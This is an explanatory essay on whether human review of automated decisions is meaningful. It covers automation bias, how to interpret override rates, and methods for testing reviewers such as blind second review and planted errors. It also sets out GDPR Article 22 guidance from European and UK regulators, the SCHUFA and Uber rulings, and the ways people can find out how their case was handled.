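In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received information about errors later said they had noticed some in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. People who notice errors don't necessarily correct them, but according to the paper's title, warnings also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so if a manager asks reviewers whether they like the tool,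 the most positive answers may come from those it has misled most.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and names automation bias as a concern. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of the bias is enough, because a system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause the bias. A warning would do little to help the reviewer who has time for only seven changes a day.

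Another approach is to change when reviewers see the advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested this in experiments where people first made their own prediction. Some then received advice from the software only when it was likely to improve on that prediction. They predicted more accurately than people who received advice every time, and responded more strongly to the advice they got. People who received advice every time often failed to recognise when it was most useful.

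For triage, this suggests asking reviewers to record a provisional decision before the score appears. The office would also have a record of every case where the score changed a reviewer's mind. But this takes more time, and a reviewer in a hurry could enter a guess and wait for the score.

### What happens in real offices

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The reasons given were lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

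The figure alone does not prove that the review was nominal, though it may well have been. Nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong. Staff also interviewed people to get the answers the software used, so a clerk who disliked the likely result could have recorded an answer differently without an override appearing in the statistics.

A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence in the other direction. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about each family, including what the caller had said. Experienced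 reviewers with a second source of evidence can evidently catch some of a machine's mistakes.

The most recent field evidence comes from British recruitment. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* announced the findings on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, they draw on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

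ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers generally told hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who would go forward. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. They weighed up the candidates at the top and either accepted the scores of those at the bottom without scrutiny or did nothing about them.

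The ICO's case study uses the same colours as the visa tool. A manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. Successful candidates in the same process got a real human decision, so this is the selective automation that Binns and Veale described.

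The ICO's summary has clear limits because the regulator did not carry out an audit, name the employers, count how many had the problem or study outcomes for candidates. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem could be worse among employers generally. The same page cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

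Organisations describe their own checking more favourably. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research on organisations that had adopted AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The manager in the ICO's case study could have said yes if asked whether outputs were checked. It would be more useful to ask how long staff spend on a case that the software has marked for rejection.

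### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of machine outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate, and people often cite it as evidence that review is real or nominal, but it means little without the tool's error rate. Suppose reviewers change 3% of outputs. If the tool is wrong in 3% of cases and reviewers change only those outputs, 3% is ideal. If the tool is wrong in 20% of cases, they have caught at most 3 of every 20 errors.

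Even these are best cases, because they assume that every change was right. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An office usually knows only the left-hand side. The table gives the range of possible results when the override rate is 3% and each case has two possible outcomes.

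| Tool's error rate | Most errors reviewers can have caught | Final error rate if every change was right | Final error rate if every change was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 15% | 17% | 23% |

A high override rate isn't reassuring either. If reviewers change 30% of the outputs of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, they replace a correct output with a wrong one in at least 25% of all cases. They might be ignoring the tool, or overriding it in line with their own prejudices, as some professionals did in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues.

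The same arithmetic makes the Polish figure look worse. If the software put even one person in ten in the wrong profile, staff who changed fewer than 1% of profiles caught fewer than a tenth of its errors. They could have caught nearly all the errors only if the software was right more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe of a tool that predicted people's job prospects from a short interview.

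An office can learn more from the rate by counting changes separately for each stream, each group of applicants and each direction. If a 3% rate consisted entirely of green cases that reviewers turned into refusals, review would not have helped anyone the software had flagged. But no breakdown shows how many errors reviewers missed, so the office has to test the reviewers to find out.

### Blind second review

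In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the score, the label, the stream or the first decision. The office then compares the two sets of decisions.

Suppose an office mixes 200 files that the software rated red with 200 it rated green and gives them to new readers without the ratings, so that they cannot guess which files were red. The original reviewers, who saw the ratings, refused 90 of the red files (45%). The new readers refuse 60 (30%). Careful readers often disagree about a single file, but if the office assigns readers at random, strict and lenient ones should roughly balance out over 200 files. The gap of 15 percentage points therefore suggests that the red label, or something else in the handling of red cases, made the original reviewers stricter.

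The gap between the two rates does not show who was right. The score may reflect real information that is missing from the file, in which case the blind readers were too lenient. If the two rates match, the blind readers may have the same biases as the software. The test is also slow, since reading 400 files at 20 minutes each takes about 133 hours.

A manager can rig the test by choosing easy files or by leaving the first reviewer's notes where the second reviewer will see them. Someone outside the team should select the sample and remove the notes from the files.

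### Planted errors

An office can also insert cases in which the software's output is deliberately wrong and count how many reviewers correct. Goulas and colleagues in effect did this in an experiment with school marks. The cases should be invented, so that no real applicant gets a wrong decision if a reviewer misses the error.

Reviewers who catch all 60 planted errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1 error in 20, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If their true miss rate were *p*, the chance of catching all 60 would be (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. When reviewers miss none, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so showing that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 errors without a single miss. If reviewers missed three of the 60, the upper limit would rise to about 12%.

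These limits apply to the team as a whole. If 20 reviewers each saw three of the planted errors, one of them could be confirming nearly everything while the team's result still looked respectable. Establishing the 5% limit for each reviewer separately would take 1,200 planted errors.

Reviewing sixty cases at 20 minutes each takes only about 20 hours, but someone also has to invent convincing files. They may be tempted to plant errors that are easy to write and spot, such as a missing passport number. If reviewers miss these errors, that is strong evidence that their review is nominal, but catching them does little to show that they would notice a plausible but wrong judgement about someone's finances.

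The office also needs to include correct outputs among the test cases, or a reviewer who changes everything will get full marks. It should plant errors in both directions, since the Greek teachers treated the AI's harsh and generous mistakes differently. It should also spread the cases over months, because reviewers who know when they are being tested will read more carefully than usual.

### Random re-routing

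Random re-routing means sending a random sample of cases to a different stream from the one the software chose. It tests how the routing itself affects people, whereas blind review and planted errors test the reviewers. In the invented visa office, it could show how many problems the one-minute check misses. Giving 300 randomly chosen green files the full 20 minutes would take an extra 95 hours. If officials then refused 30 of them, the office could estimate that about 10% of green files would fail a full examination, give or take 3 or 4 percentage points.

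Choosing files at random makes the re-routed ones similar, on average, to the rest. If staff instead picked files that looked suspicious, they would find more problems but learn little about the rest.

A re-routed file normally gets both more time and a red label, so this test cannot show which one changed the result. The office could separate the two effects by giving another random group the extra time without the label. Some applicants with straightforward cases will also wait longer or face more questions because of the test. Sending red cases to the quick stream instead would avoid this, but it may let through a case that should have failed, which many offices will not accept where safety is involved.

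Officials can undermine the test if they recognise a re-routed file, for example because it is unusually tidy for the red queue, and approve it without the usual scrutiny. Managers can also undermine it by exempting whole categories of applicants as too sensitive for a lottery, since routing may do the most harm in those categories.

### Time logs

Case-handling software can record when a reviewer opened a file, which documents they looked at and when they decided. Many systems probably hold some of this data already, so the test requires little beyond analysis. The records are most useful as evidence that a review did not happen. If a manager rejected 40 candidates in two minutes without opening their answers, the records are enough, without an experiment, to establish that the candidates did not get a meaningful review.

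Long review times are much weaker evidence, since a reviewer can open a file and leave it unread. An experienced official may also need only a minute for a case that takes a beginner 15. Averages can mislead too, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones. The share of cases that took less than, say, 30 seconds is more useful, reported separately for each label and outcome. In the ICO's case study, that would have immediately shown the difference between green and red candidates.

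Reviewers who learn that managers are timing them will leave files open longer and click through every document, and a minimum time per case would encourage this. Staff may also reasonably object to detailed monitoring of their work. An office could limit both problems by looking at patterns across a team instead of scoring individuals. Because logs cover every case, the office can also use them to decide where to run the expensive tests. If red rejections take 20 seconds in one team and ten minutes in another, the first team's files are the ones to send for blind review.

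## When the law counts human involvement as meaningful

Blind reviews, planted errors and time logs can show how much a reviewer adds to a machine's output, but whether that is enough is a legal question. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing but does not define "solely". Regulators have issued guidance on it, and they agree more about the powers a reviewer needs than about the time, information and freedom needed to use them.

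### What regulators require of a reviewer

The main European test comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the guidelines treat the decision as solely automated. If a reviewer weighs other factors before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22.

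"Actual influence" makes sense for a whole process but is hard to test in a single case. The result is the same whether a reviewer studied the file and agreed with the software or never opened it. A regulator therefore has to look at the conditions in which reviewers worked and any record of what they did. The guidelines tell controllers to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks of an organisation's data processing.

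*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), is mainly about those working conditions. The AEPD considers that a reviewer needs the power to change the outcome. A prison officer, for example, lacks that power over a reoffending prediction that a judge will use to decide on parole. The reviewer also needs training, freedom from pressure, and enough information, tools and time for each case. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute. The AEPD also counts less obvious pressures, such as when an employer has invested in the software and discourages staff from questioning it.

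*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a March consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, makes similar points in more detail. It describes a manager who sees that a performance alert belongs to a different employee but has never learned how to correct the system, and so cannot use any formal authority they may have. The document also warns that a red risk score can suggest guilt, and it is explicitly not a checklist. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final guidance to 23 July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes that guidance as the result of the consultation and lists the same themes of people, technology, design, process and governance.

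Article 22A of the UK GDPR uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D allows a minister to specify in regulations which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

The British regulator's reading is in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March 2026. It lists five criteria. The reviewer should:

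- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks do not count. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either.

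The British guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported in October that the regulator was still collecting evidence for that code. The Information Commission was by then responsible for the code, having taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Organisations would benefit from clearer guidance, as the ICO (2026) noted evidence in a draft impact assessment that they put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

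| | Article 29 Working Party | AEPD | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has the power or assigned task to alter the outcome | May overrule the output and can do so in practice | Has discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Competence | Required, without detail | Understands the subject, the system and its limits | Could make the decision and broadly understands the algorithm, alone or in a team | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks |
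| Information | All relevant data | Everything behind the output, plus whatever else the case needs | All relevant factors, including ones the algorithm ignores | The relevant data and factors behind the decision |
| Time | Not mentioned | Enough for each decision | Enough for the kind of decision; daily targets are a warning sign | Not listed, but the reviewer must assess every decision |
| Independence | Not mentioned | No pressure from inside or outside the organisation | Free to disagree without punishment | Not listed |
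| Timing | Controller records the stage | Before the decision takes effect | Before the final decision, and possibly at several points | Before the decision takes effect, while it can still change |

The gaps on time and independence matter because review most often becomes nominal when reviewers lack one or the other. A company could argue that its managers meet the British criteria because they have training, authority and access to every file, even if they have only 20 seconds for each one. The ICO could answer that nobody can take the relevant data into account in 20 seconds. The ICO would probably be right, but the guidance would have given the company clearer notice if it had listed time as a criterion.

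The regulators also differ on whether a reviewer must look beyond the software's data. Both the British and the Dutch documents use the example of an employee whom a clocking-in system flags for lateness. In the British version, an HR manager reviews the system's data and issues a warning, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch version, the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. The British guidance apparently doesn't require the manager to find out about such an appointment.

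The ICO wants reviewers to understand the system, but the most independent reviewer may be one who never sees its output. An official who decides a visa application from scratch, without seeing the risk rating, can judge it properly while knowing nothing about the software. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens remarks that a reviewer without insight into an algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment. A full reassessment might be the best outcome for the applicant. Requiring reviewers to understand the system makes more sense when they see a score and have to decide how much weight to give it.

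None of the documents explains how to weigh the criteria against each other. A reviewer who meets all or none of them is easy to classify. A well-trained official with full authority but too little time is harder to classify, and probably more common.

### When a score is itself the decision

All these criteria depend on knowing which decision the human is supposed to influence. The CJEU made that less clear in SCHUFA (C-634/21) by treating the calculation of a credit score as a decision in its own right.

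To reach this result, the court first read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It then found that the calculation was profiling and therefore automated processing. Finally, it held that the score itself significantly affected the person, because the lender "draws strongly" on it and a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank employee's later involvement could not change how the score had come about.

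The judgment does not set a percentage for "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement with the score is ambiguous, as is a low override rate, because a lender's staff may be copying the score or may be examining each file and finding the same debts that lowered it.

It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a triage score that an organisation produces and uses itself. On the narrow reading, it does not, because the judgment refers to a score that an agency sends to a third party, and the court wanted to close the gap in protection that this split had created. There is no such gap when an immigration office both rates and decides the applications it receives, since it can be held accountable for both steps. The only question would then be whether an official was meaningfully involved in the final decision.

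On the broad reading, it does not matter whether the same organisation produces the score and acts on it, because the court's definition of a decision does not depend on this. If it did matter, a bank could avoid the ruling by building its own scoring model and applying it as strictly as before, leaving the rejected customer no better off. The broad reading of "decision" therefore seems better, but the score must still have a legal or similarly significant effect, and most triage scores are further from the final result than SCHUFA's was.

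### How the Dutch authority applied this to tax returns

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice to the Dutch minister responsible for taxation, is the fullest attempt to apply SCHUFA inside one organisation. The tax office runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. Returns that trigger no rule go down a "green lane" and are assessed automatically. A return that triggers a rule may go to an official for a manual check.

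The authority interprets "decision" very broadly, to cover every choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Both selecting a return and not selecting it are decisions. Software that labels 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%. On this view, the official acts after the decision but before its consequences, whereas most people would picture the official acting between the application and the decision.

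In this approach, the requirement of a significant effect limits Article 22. The authority says that extra questions, a later answer, a routine check or a higher chance that the office finds a genuine mistake will not normally have such an effect. A higher chance of serious consequences can be significant, and so can effects that last, recur or spread to other settings. Examples would be a selection that triggers a full check every year, or a risk label that the office automatically shares with other agencies.

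The authority also considers how a type of decision could affect people, not only how it affected one person. It takes this approach from a Dutch appeal ruling about the taxi platform Ola. This offers an answer to one of Binns and Veale's five complications, whether an effect has to happen before it counts. An office could then work out in advance whether Article 22 applies to its routing.

Applied to tax returns, this approach produces different results for the two streams:

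- In the green lane, the automatic assessment has legal effect and no human is involved. Dutch law lets public bodies make such decisions if they do not rest on profiling. The authority considers the assessment separate from the profiling that cleared the return, because its amount comes from figures that the taxpayer, a bank or an employer supplied.
- After a manual check, the assessment falls outside Article 22, provided the official tests whether the assumption behind the selection is true of this taxpayer. If a rule selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official has to find out whether this one did. An official who does not know how the rule works is not meaningfully involved.

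This avoids the objection that a broad idea of "decision" would make nearly all decision-support software unlawful. It also shifts most of the uncertainty to the meaning of "significant". The authority acknowledges that EU lawmakers gave little guidance on that word and that it cannot provide a binding definition. The practical result, as summarised in an answer in the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), is that an office may select cases by risk without a special statute if it uses the selection only to decide whether to make inquiries and any consequences come only after manual handling. The office must also meet other conditions, including checks for discrimination.

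The authority then asked the tax office about its tools and reported the answers in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). The office was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know for some. The authority told the office to check whether the reported involvement was meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

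The same letter gives the clearest short test in these documents: involvement is meaningful if a human's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. In its 2024 advice, the authority wanted officials to know precisely how a selection rule worked, but in the 2025 letter it accepted a general understanding. It also rejected an argument likely to appeal to triage offices, that sending cases to a specialist team is enough to justify the criteria the software uses to select them.

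### The two Uber cases

Dutch institutions have also judged human involvement in practice, in two cases where Uber drivers lost access to their accounts. In the first, Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. A lower court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff made those decisions. The case then reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on 4 April 2023.

Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and that the drivers had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts. It concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the deactivations as solely automated.

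Uber claimed that its reviewers had made the decisions, so it had to produce evidence about them. The court did not need proof that a particular employee had failed to think about a particular driver. This matters for triage because applicants can almost never prove how an official reviewed their case. If other courts follow the same approach, an office that keeps no record of its reviewers' training and work will find it hard to rely on their involvement.

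The court also ruled that day on drivers' requests for information from Uber and Ola. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draws on those rulings to explain when an effect is significant. Automated profiling had influenced how much work drivers got, and therefore their income, or had produced serious accusations that could make them lose their taxi licence. The repetition of the decisions also mattered, as each had further financial consequences. A person's risk rating that carries over from one application to the next would share some of these features.

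The second matter ended in a fine of €824,990,000, which the Dutch authority announced in August 2026. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the EU's joint board of data protection regulators, 171 French drivers had complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The French regulator passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The events took place between 2018 and 2022.

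The authority found that Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

The fine is less relevant to nominal review than the 2023 judgment, because the court examined human reviewers and decided that their involvement did not count, whereas the authority found that the deactivations were fully automated. The fine is more useful on effects, because it covers temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. If the courts uphold it, organisations will find it harder to argue that a harmful automated step is insignificant because it was later reversed. However, losing weeks of income is a more direct harm than waiting longer for an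 official to read a file.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which a controller may make solely automated decisions. The three existing exceptions would remain, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

Under the Article 29 Working Party's current guidelines, automation is not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal by other effective, less intrusive means. A lender with enough staff to read applications may therefore struggle to justify automating them. Under the Commission's wording, having enough staff would no longer count against the lender.

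The proposal keeps the word "solely" and does not define meaningful involvement, so it would not change the test for reviewers. It might change how often companies need to rely on that test, because a lender that can lawfully automate has less reason to employ someone to sign the results. The effect on public triage would be small, because immigration and tax offices generally depend on legal authorisation rather than a contract.

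The rewording may not become law, because an early draft of the national governments' position appeared to drop it. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and the current text applies until they and the European Parliament settle on a new one.

### A green file and a red file

Suppose an official in the invented visa office from earlier approves a green application after one minute. The official has the authority and training to refuse it and can open every document, but probably reads very few of them. The Spanish standard calls for enough time for each decision, so this review looks nominal and the approval may well be solely automated. The ICO lists granting or refusing a visa as a decision with legal effect.

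A visa applicant with a green rating is unlikely to complain about being approved, but the office still needs a legal basis, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that Article 22 can cover decisions in a person's favour. The reasoning that supported the tax office's green lane may not apply here. The amount of a tax assessment comes from the figures in the return, however the software rated the taxpayer. But a visa that an official grants in one minute depends on the green rating, because the rating is why nobody looked further.

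Suppose the official refuses a green application after one minute. The applicant can argue that nobody could have considered the file properly in that time. The office can reply that the software had marked the file as low risk, so the refusal must have come from a person who noticed something. Both arguments are reasonable. Overruling the software is good evidence that the official influenced the outcome, but the official may have done so carelessly. The criteria concern whether a human was really involved, so a hasty human decision still counts.

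The official spends 20 minutes on the red file, reads the evidence and refuses the application. Judged on time, information and competence, this is meaningful involvement. But suppose the office has the Home Office's old rule that approving a red application needs a manager's agreement while refusing it does not. The official then has full authority only to refuse. The AEPD would probably treat the rule as pressure against disagreeing with the software. Under the ICO draft, the office could say that the official and the manager together had authority to change the outcome. No regulator has said how large an obstacle has to be before an official no longer counts as having that authority.

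The rating itself raises a separate question. No human took part in it, so if it is a decision, it is solely automated, and everything depends on its effect. Officials refuse 45% of red applications and 2% of green ones. That is a large difference but well short of the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. On the Dutch authority's approach, the reason for the difference matters more than its size:

- If closer examination only reveals applicants who really fail the rules, the rating has exposed genuine problems, which is not normally a significant effect.
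- If the red label makes officials refuse borderline applicants whom they would otherwise have approved, it has increased the chance of a serious and undeserved result, which can be significant.
- If the rating repeatedly sends one group for closer examination, it may become significant once the added burden is serious enough, even if each refusal is correct.

A blind second review could help distinguish the first two possibilities. But it might not be conclusive, because visa rules leave more to judgement than tax rules do, and two careful officials can disagree about whether a borderline refusal was correct.

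Regulators also treat delay differently. The AEPD gives missing a flight as an example of an effect that occurs before a human can act, so if an applicant loses a trip while waiting in the red queue, the human review comes too late to count. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that receiving a tax assessment later is not a significant effect. The two positions are compatible if the importance of a delay depends on what the person loses by it, but the software that assigns the queue may have no data on when the applicant needs to travel.

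To handle such differences, the ICO says an organisation should give the safeguards to everyone affected by a decision if it cannot reliably tell who is affected significantly. The invented office would then treat all 2,000 red ratings as significant decisions, including the 1,100 that ended in approval. This helps only if the rating is a decision, and the ICO's draft excludes systems that just apply a rule a human has already set. Its example is software that rejects payment cards a business has chosen not to accept. A points system for visa applicants also applies rules that people wrote in advance, but it uses them to evaluate personal information. The more an office can present its tool as a set of fixed sorting rules, the stronger its argument that the software makes no decisions.

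## How people can find out where a human took part

An applicant who suspects that an official merely confirmed a red rating needs evidence of what the official did, and the organisation holds nearly all of it. European law entitles people to extra information about a decision mostly when it is solely automated. If the organisation believes its staff really review each case, it will conclude that it does not owe the applicant this information. Without it, she cannot show that the organisation is wrong and that she is entitled to the information.

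This can happen without dishonesty. Many of the employers that talked to the ICO had probably misjudged their own recruitment tools in this way, so they would have seen no reason to tell a rejected candidate that software had made the decision.

Several laws and policies offer a partial way round the problem.

| Channel | Who must act, and when | What it reveals about the human role | Partially automated decisions |
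|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller, when it collects the data, or normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere | That solely automated decisions take place, with their logic and likely consequences | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The controller, within a month of a request, or three months if the request is complex | The same, plus a copy of the person's data, which can include ratings and officials' notes | Partly covered |
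| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | The organisation using a high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 or later | Only that the organisation uses the system on the person | Covered |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government bodies, by publishing a record of each tool | How staff generally use and review the tool's output | Covered |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments, before they use a system and before it affects a decision | Whether the system replaces or assists officials | Covered |
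| Australia's Privacy Act | Federal agencies and larger businesses, in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026 | Which kinds of decision software makes alone and which it contributes to | Covered if the software's part is substantial and direct |

### What a GDPR request can obtain

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same words to require a controller to disclose automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)" and to explain its logic "at least in those cases". The words "at least" allow a controller to say more about partially automated decisions, which the Article 29 Working Party called good practice, but do not require it.

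The rest of Article 15 does not depend on Article 22, so applicants can use it without proving that a decision was solely automated. Anyone can ask for a copy of their personal data, which includes a risk rating next to their name and an official's comments on their application. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU held that people can also learn when an organisation's staff consulted their data and why. A log showing that an official first opened a file 40 seconds before refusing the application would be good evidence of nominal review.

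An applicant is more likely to get this evidence by asking for specific items than by asking whether a human was involved, since the honest answer to that question is nearly always yes. She could ask for:

- every score, label and stream that the organisation assigned to her case;
- the notes that staff made about it;
- the dates and times when staff opened or changed the file;
- any move from one stream to another.

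The controller may still withhold some of this information. Article 15 protects the rights of others, including trade secrets, and British law has a separate exemption for disclosures that would harm immigration control. Even a controller that answers within its month may reply too late for a person who has 28 days to contest a refusal.

### Notice under the AI Act

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they are subject to high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them, in fields listed in an annex to the Act. This avoids the circular problem because the duty does not depend on the word "solely". A recruiter using such a system would have to tell applicants even if a manager had read every application.

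The notice does not have to include what the manager did. A candidate would learn from it that software had played some part, and could then make an access request to find out more. That is still an improvement for people who would otherwise never suspect that software had scored them.

The duty was meant to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers passed an amendment in June 2026 that delayed it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the relevant part of the Act applies to the listed fields from 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that these fields include employment, migration and access to essential services, where much triage takes place.

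A system that was on the market or in use before December 2027 falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the amendment sets no final date for private organisations. An employer that installs a CV-screening tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to tell candidates about it under this article. This seems perverse, because it rewards employers for keeping old software.

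Some triage tools may also fall outside the Act because they are not AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and a simple points system might qualify. British ministers have said that neither the Streaming Tool nor its replacement used AI. An EU immigration office could say the same about a similar tool, although its ratings would affect applicants as much as an AI tool's would.

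### Registers and published policies

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, even if an official makes the final decision, and it has fields for how staff use the output, what training they get and how people can appeal. The government made it mandatory for departments in 2024 by policy rather than statute, so an applicant cannot go to court simply because a record is missing.

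Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025. The number has grown since, but people cannot judge how complete the records are without knowing how many tools the departments use. Someone who finds no entry for a visa tool cannot tell whether the department has no such tool, has an exemption or has not yet written the record.

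Canada's directive defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, so it covers triage. Federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks, and publish the results. They must also give notice that a system will make or help make a decision. For systems with the greatest potential impact, a human must make the final decision. The directive therefore requires departments to decide the human role in advance, which is more than European law usually requires.

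However, a published assessment describes the intended process and doesn't show whether a particular officer followed it. IRCC has publicly explained how it divides the work on visitor visas between software and officers, but the lawyer's account of how an application's tier swayed officers drew on internal documents the government had released.

Australia's rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. It applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The organisation's privacy policy must then list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone separately from those to which they only contribute. Readers can then see whether the organisation thinks a human takes part in each kind of decision. If a company lists its CV screening among the decisions to which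 programs only contribute, a rejected candidate can try to disprove that public statement.

The Australian rule does not require organisations to notify each person, and few applicants read privacy policies. Organisations may also disagree about whether routing is "directly" related to a decision. The rule almost certainly covers a tool that recommends refusal, but it might not cover one that only puts files in order.

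### What people have obtained so far

The best-known successes came from drivers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that six Uber drivers used access requests to ask for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, another taxi platform, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to hand over specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

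In the related case about deactivated accounts, the court ruled for three of the four drivers because Uber had produced too little evidence about its reviewers. Requiring the organisation to prove what its reviewers did is the most promising solution to the circular problem.

But the drivers had to go to court and then appeal to get that far. People who send a request and accept the first answer will usually learn much less. Regulators can help people who were never told about the software. The EDPB notes that Uber's recent fine rested partly on Article 13. However, that finding came years after the drivers needed the information.

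Freedom-of-information requests and litigation revealed some of the factors in the Home Office's marriage-investigation tool and the rates at which couples failed its checks, by nationality, but not enough to settle whether the tool was biased. Couples also could not learn from these figures why they had failed or how carefully an official had then looked at their case.

A couple who wanted to challenge their result would need both their own file and figures for many couples. The file might show that an official spent five minutes on their case after the software gave them a fail, but only the figures could show whether officials ever disagreed with the software.

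### Proposed limits on access requests

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make it easier for controllers to refuse access requests. They can already refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The proposal would add cases where people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data" (quoted by Mondaq, a legal news site). EDRi (2026) objects that controllers could use this to refuse, delay or charge for requests that uncover discrimination and profiling.

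At present a person's motive for requesting their data matters very little. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a patient could get a free first copy of his dental records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. Under the proposal, an employer might argue that a worker who wants evidence for a dismissal case is not really concerned with data protection.

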